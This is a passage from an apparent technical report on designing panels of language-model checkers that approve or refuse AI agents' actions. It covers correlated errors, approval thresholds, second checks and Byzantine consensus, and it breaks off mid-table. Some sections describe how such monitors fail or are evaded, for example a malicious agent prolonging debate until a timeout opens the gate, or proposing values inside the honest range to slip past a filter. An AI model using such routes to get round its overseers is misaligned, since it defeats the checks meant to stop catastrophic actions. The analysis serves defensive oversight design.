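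Designers often give copies of one model different roles, hoping they will reason differently. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) tested this with three copies of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, on 100 school mathematics problems. Each copy received a different prompt, to act as a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier or a concise expert. A second program turned each copy's written reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

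The study then calculated an effective rank, which is 1 if the three texts always point in the same direction and 3 if they are unrelated. It comes from the singular values of the three embeddings, which measure how much the texts vary in each independent direction. If pⱼ is each value's share of their total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ × ln pⱼ)

The average was 2.17, so the roles had changed the reasoning only modestly. This doesn't show that three such checkers are as good as 2.17 independent ones, because the study did not compare their errors. Three explanations of one arithmetic problem will resemble one another even if the checkers make different mistakes. The value also depends on the formula. With squared singular values, which are just as common in statistics, three texts with the reported average similarity between every pair would score about 1.4.

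The study's own results suggest that text similarity is a poor guide to shared errors. Weighting votes using embeddings adjusted to be completely unrelated gave 83% accuracy, compared with 87% using the original embeddings. Repeating the whole experiment changed the accuracy of individual methods by one to three percentage points, so that difference may be due to chance.

Reid and colleagues similarly warn that comparing agents' text can mislead, because agents can express one idea in different words or use similar words for different reasoning. For a panel of fraud detectors, they suggest a more direct test in which every agent judges the same transactions, including some new kinds of fraud. If the agents sometimes disagree about familiar frauds but unanimously miss the new ones, they share a blind spot. Operators should count role prompts as diversity only if agents given those prompts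 pass such a test.

### Models from different companies

Changing the model reduces shared failures more than changing the prompt does. In the medical test, Turkmen and colleagues found hidden-score correlations of about 0.7–0.8 within a model family and 0.4–0.5 across families. The benefit depends on the task. On a broad set of exam questions, the correlation across families was 0.6–0.7, and when models judged whether film reviews were positive, the average over all pairs was 0.90.

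A panel supplied by several companies can therefore still be a model monoculture, a group whose members share weaknesses because they use the same model or very similar ones. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from Gradient Institute, the Australian organisation behind Reid and colleagues' work, advises treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign. A gate that requires unanimity opens on that same signal, so in practice this advice means auditing some unanimous approvals by another method.

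*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has the broadest evidence on what makes models make the same errors. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages don't apply to a gate, because two checkers that are both wrong about a request must have given the same answer.

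The factors behind the agreement are more useful to someone choosing checkers. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company raised the agreement between two models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. On the smaller leaderboard, a shared company added only 2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added 5 or 6. Strong models from different companies may therefore be more alike than one would expect. Part of this similarity could come from the questions, because those that two strong models both miss are more likely to have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

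Models from different companies may still be the same model. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

The same study gives a reason to choose checkers that differ from the requesting agent as well as from one another. When one model's answers served as the key for marking another's, the judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A checker that runs on the same model as the agent is likely to approve some requests for the same mistaken reason the agent made them.

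*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports even stronger dependence between models' forecasts, though its measure should be interpreted carefully. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

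Spiro concludes that the three models act as one oracle with some noise, but the correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how much they misjudge together. Each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three, which by itself creates correlation. Three forecasters who always answered close to 50%, with small independent variations, would have errors correlated at almost 1 without sharing any insight or mistake. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared weakness. If checkers had a similar lean towards approval, adding more of them would do little to correct it.

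### When weaker members help and when they hurt

Choosing checkers only because they differ can make a majority vote less accurate than its best member. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 14% of the questions.

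Voting did better than the panel's average member, which was right on about 75% of questions, but worse than its best member. Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors, noting that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The panel's unequal quality must also have contributed, because the weakest member was right on only 57.7% of questions and its vote counted as much as the strongest member's.

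This effect can occur even when errors are uncorrelated. Suppose one checker approves 2% of dangerous requests, two others approve 20% each, and all three err independently. A majority vote approves 4.6% of dangerous requests, more than twice as many as the best checker alone, mostly because the two weak checkers outvote it. Chen tried all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, and in most of them the majority vote was less accurate than the best member. On difficult questions, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member.

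When panel members are about equally accurate, a weak majority can't outvote a strong minority, and the remaining difference between panels is how much their errors overlap. Chen compared three answers from the best model with answers from three different models drawn from a group with similar accuracy. The mixed panel was more accurate in all 60 random splits of the data, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On MATH-500, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Diversity among equally accurate models appears to help, but these small gains in average accuracy don't show how much it reduces the risk of rare catastrophes.

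Turkmen and colleagues developed a procedure for selecting models that balances quality and difference. It starts with the model whose answers give the most information about the correct answer, then repeatedly adds the model that contributes the most new information beyond the answers already available. They used 80% of the medical questions to choose the models and the rest to test the panel. A panel of five models chosen this way, from four developers, was wrong on 16.3% of the test questions, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A method that penalised similar answers more crudely added models that were right only about two-thirds of the time, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

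The most accurate single model was wrong about 17% of the time, and the best panel of five improved on that by less than one percentage point. Larger panels did worse because the procedure has to learn what each pattern of votes implies. Twelve yes-or-no votes have 4,096 possible patterns, many of which occur too rarely to learn from.

In a gate that requires unanimity, weak members can't outvote a strong one. A single refusal blocks the request, so adding a checker never increases false approvals. A weak but different checker can even prevent more false approvals than a second strong checker from the same model. Suppose the first checker approves 5% of dangerous requests and the second approves 20%, with an error correlation of only 0.1. Together, they approve about 1.9% of dangerous requests, compared with 4.1% for the pair from one model. But a poor checker may also block many harmless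 requests. An operator of a unanimous gate should therefore consider only groups whose false refusals are tolerable and choose the one with the lowest co-failure rate on dangerous requests, regardless of average accuracy.

### Different evidence and tests that run something

All of these choices concern how a checker reasons, but good reasoning is of little use if the evidence is wrong or missing. The Colombian test included two questions about the content of a government resolution that the prompts did not supply. Fourteen of the 15 models answered neither question correctly, and the other model answered only one correctly. Using more models, or better ones, would not have supplied the missing document.

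Supplying the document would probably help with such questions, but if every checker reads the same retrieved file and that file is out of date, they can all fail together again. At least one checker should use evidence from a different source. For the request to delete a disk that the inventory lists as unused, one checker could read the inventory and another could query the storage system for when a program last wrote to the disk. The two checkers could even use the same model, because the second would catch a stale inventory entry that the first could not detect.

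Running a test goes further, because the result depends on how the system behaves rather than on a model's judgment of it. A checker could carry out the deletion on a copy of the system and see whether any service stops working. Gradient Institute likewise recommends combining language models with different methods, such as rule-based checks and human review, but this is advice rather than a measured result. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers also showed that human review is weaker than it sounds.

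Chen's programming test gives some indication that running code can catch failures that models share. All 18 models failed on five problems, and the grading program detected those failures by running the submitted code against test cases. However, the grading program had the correct output for each test, which a gate seldom has. For example, a trial deletion can reveal a service that stops at once, but it may miss an archive that nobody needs until the following year.

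Running a test does not guarantee an independent check either. If the trial system was built from the same stale inventory, it will omit the same disk and the deletion will appear harmless. An executed test therefore needs its own column in the table of labelled cases, so the operator can count how many dangerous requests it would have stopped after every model had approved them.

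## Setting the number of approvals and choosing which cases get a second check

After choosing its checkers, an operator has to decide how many of them must approve a request. In economics, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) argues that an organisation's structure affects how its members' errors combine. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) applies this to committees whose members can only vote for or against a project. Requiring unanimity rejects more bad projects than any other rule, but also more good ones. The most permissive rule, which requires only one approval, saves good projects that most members misjudge but admits many bad ones.

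In their model, a majority is the best rule if a project picked at random would break even on average and members approve bad projects as often as they reject good ones. If bad projects are common or harmful enough that the average project makes a loss, and members approve bad projects more often than they reject good ones, the best threshold is above half the committee. Both conditions probably hold for most gates meant to prevent catastrophes. With three checkers, though, "above half" could mean two approvals or three, and the choice makes a large difference.

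### Putting a price on the two errors

Li and Hai combine the two errors into one number, the expected loss of a k-of-n rule:

R(k) = P(the gate refuses a harmless request) + κ × P(the gate approves a dangerous request)

κ = (share of dangerous requests × cost of a false approval) / (share of harmless requests × cost of a false refusal)

The weight κ (kappa) reflects both how bad a false approval is and how rare dangerous requests are. To choose a threshold, the operator calculates the loss R for every k from 1 to n and picks the k with the lowest R. Li and Hai suggest estimating the shares from past cases that people have judged, and measuring the harm from both kinds of error in the same unit.

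In the running case, one false refusal can serve as the unit. If a catastrophe costs as much as C false refusals, κ is about C/10,000, because there are 9,999 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Multiplying R by the number of harmless requests gives a more readable version:

annual loss = false refusals + C × false approvals

In the running case, each checker refuses 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others. A 2-of-3 rule blocks a harmless request if at least two checkers refuse it, which has probability 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%. A 3-of-3 rule blocks it if any checker refuses, which has probability 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. The table lists the results for a year.

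| Rule | False approvals | False refusals | Loss if C = 10,000 | Loss if C = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 12.5 | 8 | 125,000 | 6,261,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 1.47 | 1,200 | 15,900 | 737,000 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.007 | 58,800 | 68,900 | 562,000 |
| 9 of 9 | 1.000 | 166,000 | 176,000 | 666,000 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 999,900 | 999,900 | 999,900 |

Requiring all three checkers to approve, instead of two of the three, prevents 0.465 false approvals a year and adds 57,600 false refusals. Unanimity is therefore better if a catastrophe is worse than 57,600/0.465, or about 124,000, false refusals. Going from three unanimous checkers to nine prevents only another 0.0065 false approvals a year and adds 107,000 false refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is worse than about 16 million false refusals.

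The operator needs only a rough estimate of C, the number of refusals that would be as bad as one catastrophe. With three checkers, requiring one approval is best only if C is below about 106, and requiring two is best from there up to 124,000. An operator who is confident that C is between 200,000 and 800,000 can require all three approvals without a more precise estimate.

The operator can also refuse everything, an option Sah and Stiglitz leave out by assuming that some committee makes a profit. In the running case, refusing everything is better than the 3-of-3 rule once a catastrophe is as bad as more than about 935,000 refusals. The nine-checker unanimous gate is therefore never the best choice, because at 16 million refusals per catastrophe the operator would do better to switch the fleet off. This calculation treats a million refusals as a million times as bad as one, and a complete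 shutdown would probably be worse than that. But if a catastrophe is bad enough, no choice of k makes the fleet worth running, and the operator has to reduce the shared failures.

### Allowing one refusal in a larger panel

If the operator can run five checkers, a 4-of-5 rule is also better than unanimity among three. It lets through fewer dangerous requests (1.001 a year) and blocks fewer harmless ones (3,800). One mistaken refusal no longer blocks a request, and without a shared failure, four checkers instead of three have to err before a dangerous request passes. Sah and Stiglitz similarly found that when committee members err independently, the best number of approvals rises as the committee grows, but by less than the number of added members.

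The size of this advantage depends on checkers refusing harmless requests independently. If instead every checker refuses the same 1% of harmless requests, which is half of the 2% each one refuses, the 4-of-5 rule blocks about 11,000 harmless requests a year and the 3-of-3 rule blocks 39,700. The larger panel still blocks fewer, but by a smaller factor. The break-even point between 2-of-3 and 3-of-3 also falls, from 124,000 refusals to about 63,000.

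The 4-of-5 rule compares less favourably in the earlier section's Gaussian model with a hidden-score correlation of 0.6, where it lets through about 1.06 dangerous requests a year, against 0.77 for 3-of-3. An operator with a table of labelled votes can count both kinds of error for each rule it is considering, without having to decide which model is right.

More checkers also cost more to run, although not always in proportion. Sah and Stiglitz distinguish a committee, in which everyone evaluates every project, from a hierarchy, in which the next level sees a project only if the level below approved it. The hierarchy accepts the same projects as a unanimous committee but may need fewer evaluations. A gate saves little this way, because nearly all its requests are harmless and pass every level. Asking three checkers in turn and stopping at the first rejection takes an average of 2.94 calls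 per request instead of 3. A majority of three saves more, averaging 2.04 calls, because the gate consults the third checker only if the first two disagree. The 4-of-5 rule averages about 4.07.

Grouping checkers into teams can accidentally change the number of approvals needed. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) gives an example in which nine agents vote in three teams, each team leader reports only the team's majority, and the system follows the majority of leaders. If two teams approve by 2–1 and the third refuses by 3–0, the system approves with only four of nine votes. Having leaders report vote counts instead of verdicts avoids the problem with almost no extra work.

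### How much a better threshold gained in practice

Li and Hai measured how much the choice of k matters with real language models. They used 28 models, ranging from an open model with half a billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to judge 1,557 items in four tasks. In fact checking, the models decided whether a passage supported a claim. In mathematics, half of the 400 worked solutions contained one planted arithmetic error. In code review, 157 of the 357 programs contained a small change that made them fail an official test. In the fourth task, the proposed answer to a question was either true or a common misconception. Every model voted four times to approve or reject each item, giving 174,384 votes.

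The hidden-score correlation between open models from different families was nearly the same on good items (0.58) as on bad ones (0.60). After adjustment for accuracy and task, models from the same family were no more likely to err on the same bad items than models from different families. This conflicts with the clear family effect that Turkmen and colleagues found on medical questions.

The models gave these votes without reasoning first. When 11 of the open models could reason before voting, their correlation on bad items fell in all four tasks, by 0.13 to 0.36, although the fall in mathematics could be due to chance. The eight frontier models showed no clear change in the two tasks where Li and Hai could measure one. Reasoning may make weaker checkers more independent, but there is no good evidence yet that it does this for the strongest ones.

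To compare thresholds, Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations on the odd-numbered items, used these estimates to choose k for panels of three to nine, and measured the loss on the even-numbered items. They did this for five values of κ, from 0.25 to 4.

| Method of choosing k | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest expected loss, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
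| Lowest expected loss, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

On this scale, an operator who ignored the votes and either approved or refused everything, whichever was cheaper at each κ, would score 75.

Most of the improvement came from accounting for how harmful each kind of error is, which alone reduced the loss by 7.75 units, or 82% of the total reduction. Including the correlations reduced it by a further 1.73 units (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33). The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, so the difference must often have had little effect on the loss. Together, the two steps reduced the loss by only 2% for panels made of one model's repeated votes, compared with 20% for panels of different models.

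An operator choosing k should therefore decide how harmful a wrong approval is compared with a wrong rejection before putting much effort into modelling correlations between the agents' errors. Those correlations still determine how much risk remains under the best rule, including the minimum risk that remains under any majority vote in the Gaussian model.

The experiment covers only the lenient end of the range that matters for catastrophes. In the running case, κ = 4 means that a catastrophe is as bad as about 40,000 refusals, and many operators would set that number far higher. About half the test items were bad, so errors on them were frequent enough to measure. The method also cannot reliably estimate correlations for a checker that approves less than 5% of bad items or more than 95% of good ones, as a good gate checker would. This is another reason to count joint errors directly.

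### When unanimous approval is weaker evidence

More approvals usually make a request look safer, but Li and Hai show that this can reverse when all or nearly all checkers approve. In their example, each of nine checkers approves 75% of good items and 25% of bad ones. If errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, nine approvals can be weaker evidence of quality than eight.

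The effect is large in the running example. The table shows how five checkers would split on the requests that at least three of them approve.

| Votes for and against | Harmless requests a year | Dangerous requests a year | Harmless for each dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 904,000 | 1.00 | 904,000 |
| 4–1 | 92,200 | 0.0013 | 73 million |
| 3–2 | 3,800 | 0.060 | 63,000 |

A request that only one of five checkers refuses is far less likely to be dangerous than one that all five approve. In the running case, a shared failure misleads every checker, so it can be present when all five approve but not when one refuses. A request with one refusal could therefore be dangerous only if the other four checkers had made separate mistakes, which hardly ever happens.

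The reversal begins with four checkers. With three, a 2–1 approval is still a worse sign than a 3–0 approval. There is one dangerous request for every 124,000 harmless ones among 2–1 approvals, compared with one for every 935,000 among 3–0 approvals. The effect would also be weaker in a real gate if some shared failures misled most checkers but not all.

Refusing every unanimously approved request would block 90% of the fleet's harmless work. A gate can instead send some of these requests to a second check, if the operator can decide which ones.

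### Close votes or unanimous ones

Many designs send only close votes to a second checker, because disagreement is a reasonable sign of a hard case. Krishnamaneni and Kurni used a mathematical model, with no actual agents, to calculate when this is the best use of a limited number of checks.

In the model, nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question. In 90% of cases, each worker has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. In the other 10%, a shared failure such as a misleading document raises that chance to 80% or 90%. A verifier's verdict replaces the majority's and is wrong 2% of the time, with or without a shared failure.

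The value of a check depends on how often the majority is wrong at a given vote margin. With a margin of m votes, the number of wrong votes is either a = (9 − m)/2, if the majority is right, or b = (9 + m)/2, if it is wrong. Let f₀(j) be the binomial probability of j wrong votes in ordinary cases and f₁(j) the same probability during a shared failure. Then

P(majority wrong | m) = [0.9 f₀(b) + 0.1 f₁(b)] / [0.9 (f₀(a) + f₀(b)) + 0.1 (f₁(a) + f₁(b))]

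Subtracting the verifier's 2% error rate gives the expected benefit of checking one case. The best policy checks the margins with the largest benefit first until the budget runs out. The formula gives these error rates for the majority:

| Vote | Shared failure misleads each worker 80% of the time | Shared failure misleads each worker 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
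| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

If workers are wrong 80% of the time in a shared failure and right 80% of the time otherwise, both kinds of case produce close and lopsided votes equally often. A wide margin is then no sign of a shared failure, and close votes are the best ones to check. Checking the 5–4 and 6–3 votes, which make up 26% of cases, lowers the overall error rate from 11.57% to 7.93%, compared with 9.06% when the same number of cases is checked at random.

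When each agent has a 90% chance of being wrong in a shared failure, shared failures are much more likely than ordinary cases to produce a unanimous vote, and nearly a quarter of unanimous verdicts are wrong. If 24% of cases can get a second check, checking the closest votes leaves an error rate of 9.98%, which is worse than the 9.41% from checking cases at random. Checking the unanimous votes first, then the 5–4 votes and a few of the 8–1 votes, reduces the error rate to 6.73%.

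A moderate change in how thoroughly a shared failure misleads the workers therefore reverses which policy is best. Few operators know how thoroughly such a failure would mislead their own checkers. Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend sampling cases at every vote margin and checking them against trusted labels to estimate how often the majority and the verifier are both wrong. They also recommend recording which sources each agent used, because a unanimous mistake can come from a source they all used.

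In the five-checker running case, as in the 90% column, a second check is most useful for 3–2 approvals, then for unanimous ones, and least useful for 4–1 approvals. A perfect second check on all 3,800 of the 3–2 approvals would prevent one catastrophe about every 17 years. Nearly all the remaining risk lies among the 904,000 unanimous approvals, and checking a random tenth of them would prevent only one catastrophe every ten years. Random checks can reveal whether shared failures exist, but preventing them requires checking far more requests.

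The vote margin also doesn't reflect how much damage a request could do. Suppose every shared failure in the running case involved an irreversible action, and such actions made up 1% of requests. Checking all the unanimous approvals in that group would take about 9,000 checks a year and cover all of the shared risk. Real shared failures won't all fall in one small group, but the potential damage is often clear from the request, and it is probably a better basis for choosing second checks than the vote margin alone.

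### A second checker with the same blind spot

All these gains require a verifier that works well during shared failures. Krishnamaneni and Kurni also calculated error rates for a verifier that is always wrong during a shared failure, which could happen if it reads the same misleading document as the workers. This verifier is wrong in all of the 10% of cases with a shared failure and in 2% of the rest. With workers misled 80% of the time, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than the 11.57% with no checks. The verifier is more accurate than the majority only on 5–4 votes, where the majority is wrong 26% of the time. Checking only those votes gives the lowest error rate, 10.39%.

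A gate can avoid some of this harm by letting the second checker overturn the panel's approvals but not its refusals, so that it cannot add false approvals. But if the second checker shares the panel's blind spot, it will still miss the dangerous requests the operator added it to catch, and it will add false refusals of its own. For example, a second model reading the same stale inventory would approve the same deletion. A second check helps most if it uses different evidence or a different method, such as a formal proof.

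### Reading the reasoning before overturning a vote

Some methods decide whether the majority is wrong by using what the agents wrote as well as how they voted. Yang and colleagues' method splits each agent's explanation into steps and merges the steps that mean the same thing. Where the explanations diverge, a judge model sees the shared steps and a few steps from each branch, and chooses the better-supported branch. The method was on average 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting across four ways of organising the agents and four sets of questions.

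Overturning votes also loses some correct answers. On school arithmetic, the method recovered 65% of the correct minority answers but lost 2.7% of the correct majorities, so it helps if correct minorities are at least 4% as common as correct majorities. An ordinary judge model, which compared whole answers, recovered only 6.7% and lost 10.4%. The method's gains also shrank as the agents improved. They were between 0.4 and 0.7 points with the strongest model tested on arithmetic, which has only seven billion parameters.

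*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar danger in letting a language model overrule a panel. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions and then debated them for two rounds. They ended with a 2–1 split on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175. GPT-4o then read the full debates and corrected 70 wrong majorities but overturned 94 correct ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 percentage points.

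He and colleagues did better with a small statistical classifier. It uses 22 features of each debate, such as how often agents endorsed one another's arguments and whether the minority kept its position, along with GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning. The classifier changed 39 majority answers from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong, a gain of 1.71 points. That figure is probably optimistic, because they tuned the cut-off for each set of questions on the same predictions they used to measure the gain. With one cut-off for all six sets, also chosen in hindsight, the gain was 1.08 points.

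Both studies give equal weight to correcting a wrong answer and overturning a right one. For a gate, approving a dangerous request is far worse than refusing a harmless one, so even a poor judge can be useful if it can only turn approvals into refusals. Suppose a judge performed as GPT-4o did in the debates and reviewed the 2–1 approvals in the three-checker running case. It would overturn 18% of the harmless ones, or 10,600 a year, and stop 40% of the dangerous ones, or 0.19 a year. That is about 57,000 refusals for each catastrophe prevented, less than half as many as requiring unanimity. With the error rates of He and colleagues' classifier, it would be about 10,000. These rates come from quiz questions and may not carry over to dangerous requests, so the comparison shows only that a second check on split approvals can take fewer refusals per catastrophe prevented than a stricter vote.

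The classifier never re-examines a unanimous vote. On about 16% of the questions in the debate experiment, no agent finished with the right answer. Similarly, in the running case, the one dangerous request a year that misleads all three checkers would never reach a judge that reviews only split votes.

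## Letting agents confer and reach agreement when some are faulty

The checkers described so far vote without hearing from one another. Under a majority rule, a lone checker that notices the inventory is out of date loses the vote. If it could tell the others to look at the date on the file, they might change their votes. But a checker that has misread the file can also persuade the others, and a compromised one can lie to them.

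### The Byzantine generals problem

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is an early study of how a group can reach agreement when some members lie. It describes generals camped around a city who must all attack or all retreat. They communicate only by messenger, and some are traitors who may tell different generals different things. The loyal generals need a procedure that brings them all to the same decision whatever the traitors do. The practical concern was computers with redundant parts, in which a broken component can send conflicting readings to the others.

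The problem reduces to delivering one order. A commander sends "attack" or "retreat" to his lieutenants, and the procedure must meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

A group can use such a procedure to hold a vote by letting each general in turn act as commander and announce his choice. Every loyal general then has the same list of votes and applies the same rule to it.

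Three generals cannot be sure of reaching agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders an attack, but the second lieutenant, a traitor, tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second truthfully reports his order, so the first receives the same messages as before and must again attack. By the same reasoning, the second must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

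A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each obeys the majority of the three orders he now holds, or retreats if there is no majority. There are two cases:

- If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant holds the true order from the commander, the true order from the other loyal lieutenant and possibly a false one from the traitor. The true order wins by at least two to one.
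- If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on their orders faithfully. They all hold the same three orders, however inconsistent, and so reach the same result.

Tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, which is the rule from the first section with f in place of B. To see why, suppose 3f generals could tolerate f traitors. Then three generals could tolerate one traitor by each simulating f of the 3f generals, since the traitor would control only f of them. But three generals cannot tolerate one traitor, so 3f generals are too few.

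The procedure for more traitors repeats the relaying step, so the number of messages rises quickly. Delivering one order takes 9 messages among four generals and 156 among the seven needed to tolerate two traitors. If all seven announce a vote, they send 1,092 messages. With unforgeable signatures, a traitor can no longer misreport what a loyal general said, so three generals can reach agreement even if one is a traitor.

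### The same decision, right or wrong

Lamport and his co-authors also wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They argued that a few traitors can change the result of a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could be called bad. That argument does not hold for a gate, because four checkers could split evenly over deleting the only copy of the customer records, and deleting it would still be a catastrophe.

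Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their procedure can guarantee only that all processors use the same value. In a gate, it can ensure that every checker uses the same inventory, but not that the inventory is current.

An agreement procedure can reach a wrong decision whether mistaken checkers are counted as loyal or faulty. If a loyal checker is one that follows the procedure, a checker that honestly misjudges a request is still loyal, and the procedure can produce a unanimous wrong decision. To guarantee a correct decision, an operator has to count mistaken checkers as faulty. That guarantee holds only if at most f checkers are faulty, and a shared failure can make more than f wrong at once.

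In the running case, four checkers can tolerate one fault, but two or more err on about 1.9 dangerous requests a year. Seven checkers can tolerate two faults, and three or more err on about 1.2 requests a year. Ten checkers can tolerate three faults, and four or more err on 1.05 requests a year. Adding checkers never brings this number below one, because the checkers share one failure a year.

Many gates do not need a Byzantine procedure. If one trusted program collects the votes, a faulty checker can send it only one vote, and no checker relies on another's report of how a third voted. The procedure is useful when several machines must each act on the result, or when the operator does not trust any single machine to count. It protects the count but does not change the gate's false approval rate, which still depends on the k-of-n rule.

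### Language models that have to agree

The classical results assume that loyal participants follow the procedure exactly. *Can AI Agents Agree?* tested whether language models can reach agreement just by talking. Each agent began with a random number between 0 and 50 and had nothing to gain from the group choosing any particular number. In every round, it sent a number and a justification to all the others, then voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two-thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents then held the same number, which had to be one of their starting numbers.

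Only 41.6% of 600 runs without any faulty agent succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs with no mention of malicious agents in the prompt and in 59.1% with a warning that there might be some.

The experiment then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Success collapsed with even one malicious agent, although by the 3f + 1 rule eight honest agents can cope with up to three. The setup also removed the main difficulty of the classical problem, because malicious agents could not send different messages to different recipients. Each setting had only 25 runs, so small differences between settings mean little, but the collapse was large.

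Nearly all these failures were timeouts, and the agents rarely agreed on an improper number. With a gate that stays shut until the agents agree, one faulty agent therefore causes delay and false refusals but not a catastrophe. But if the gate opens after a time limit so that work can continue, that agent can get a dangerous request executed by prolonging the discussion.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* found similar failures with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. It used 15 honest agents, enough in theory to tolerate seven faulty ones. At the standard setting for randomness, the honest agents agreed in 70% of runs with no faulty agent, 10% with two and 30% with four. Each percentage comes from ten runs, which probably explains why four faulty agents appear to do less harm than two. Allowing more rounds did not reliably help.

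The remedy was an old method from control theory, in which a program removes the f lowest and f highest proposals before an agent sees them. This filter raised agreement to about 100% when every agent could message every other. It also worked when the operator overestimated the number of faulty agents. With the filter set for six, all runs succeeded with zero, two or four faulty agents, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% without it. The filter added little on a network with fewer connections, where the agents already agreed in most runs.

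The faulty agents in this test pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values. According to the study, an adversary could evade the filter by proposing values inside the honest range. A gate has a more basic problem, because votes to approve or refuse have no middle, so removing extreme votes means ignoring up to f refusals. Such a filter cannot distinguish a lone checker that has spotted a danger from a faulty one.

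These experiments are consistent with the classical theorem, which establishes only that a suitable procedure exists. Ordinary code can carry out that procedure exactly, so an operator who needs Byzantine agreement should use code to exchange and count the votes, and use language models only to judge the requests.

### Weighting and filtering answers

Other protocols try to improve the decision as well as the agreement by giving better answers more influence. They differ in whom they rely on to judge the answers.

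Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared two approaches in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, weights each answer by the agent's reported confidence, so a malicious agent can gain influence by claiming to be certain. In their own method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. It discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the worst, then revises its answer using the remaining ones. The method assumes that no agent has more than F faulty neighbours, that the network stays sufficiently connected after the discards, and that each question has a checkable answer.

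They tested both on seven agents, of which four used a strong model, two used a weak one, and one was malicious and always claimed full confidence. On commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% under CP-WBFT but only from 83% to 82% with self-scoring. On mathematics problems, it fell from 81% to 50% under CP-WBFT and from 81% to 78% with self-scoring. There were only 30 commonsense questions and 100 mathematics problems, but the contrast is too large to be explained by sample size.

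Self-scoring thus protected good agents from a bad one but did not make the good ones noticeably better. It also takes many more model calls: seven agents conferring for three rounds need 49, compared with seven for a plain vote. And it relies on each agent's ability to recognise a bad answer, which agents lose when they share a failure.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a protocol in which one group of agents writes answers and a second group scores each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as invented facts and faulty logic. The protocol combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A minority of dishonest evaluators cannot move that point far, however extreme their scores. The protocol assumes an honest majority in both groups.

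Jo and Park compare several answers because in many older protocols a leader proposes one answer and the rest vote on it, so a mediocre proposal can win even if another participant has a better one. A gate normally works the same way, because it considers only the request the agent made. Asking for two or three ways of doing the task and choosing the least destructive might avoid some dangerous requests that a yes-or-no vote would let through. Jo and Park did not test this, and their median offers no protection if most evaluators share a mistake.

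### Discussion compared with separate votes

Most designers let agents confer to improve decisions rather than to guard against agents that lie. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several agents. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven test sets. The researchers took a majority vote on the first answers, then let the agents read one another's answers and revise their own for two, three or five rounds before taking a second vote.

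| Average accuracy over seven test sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
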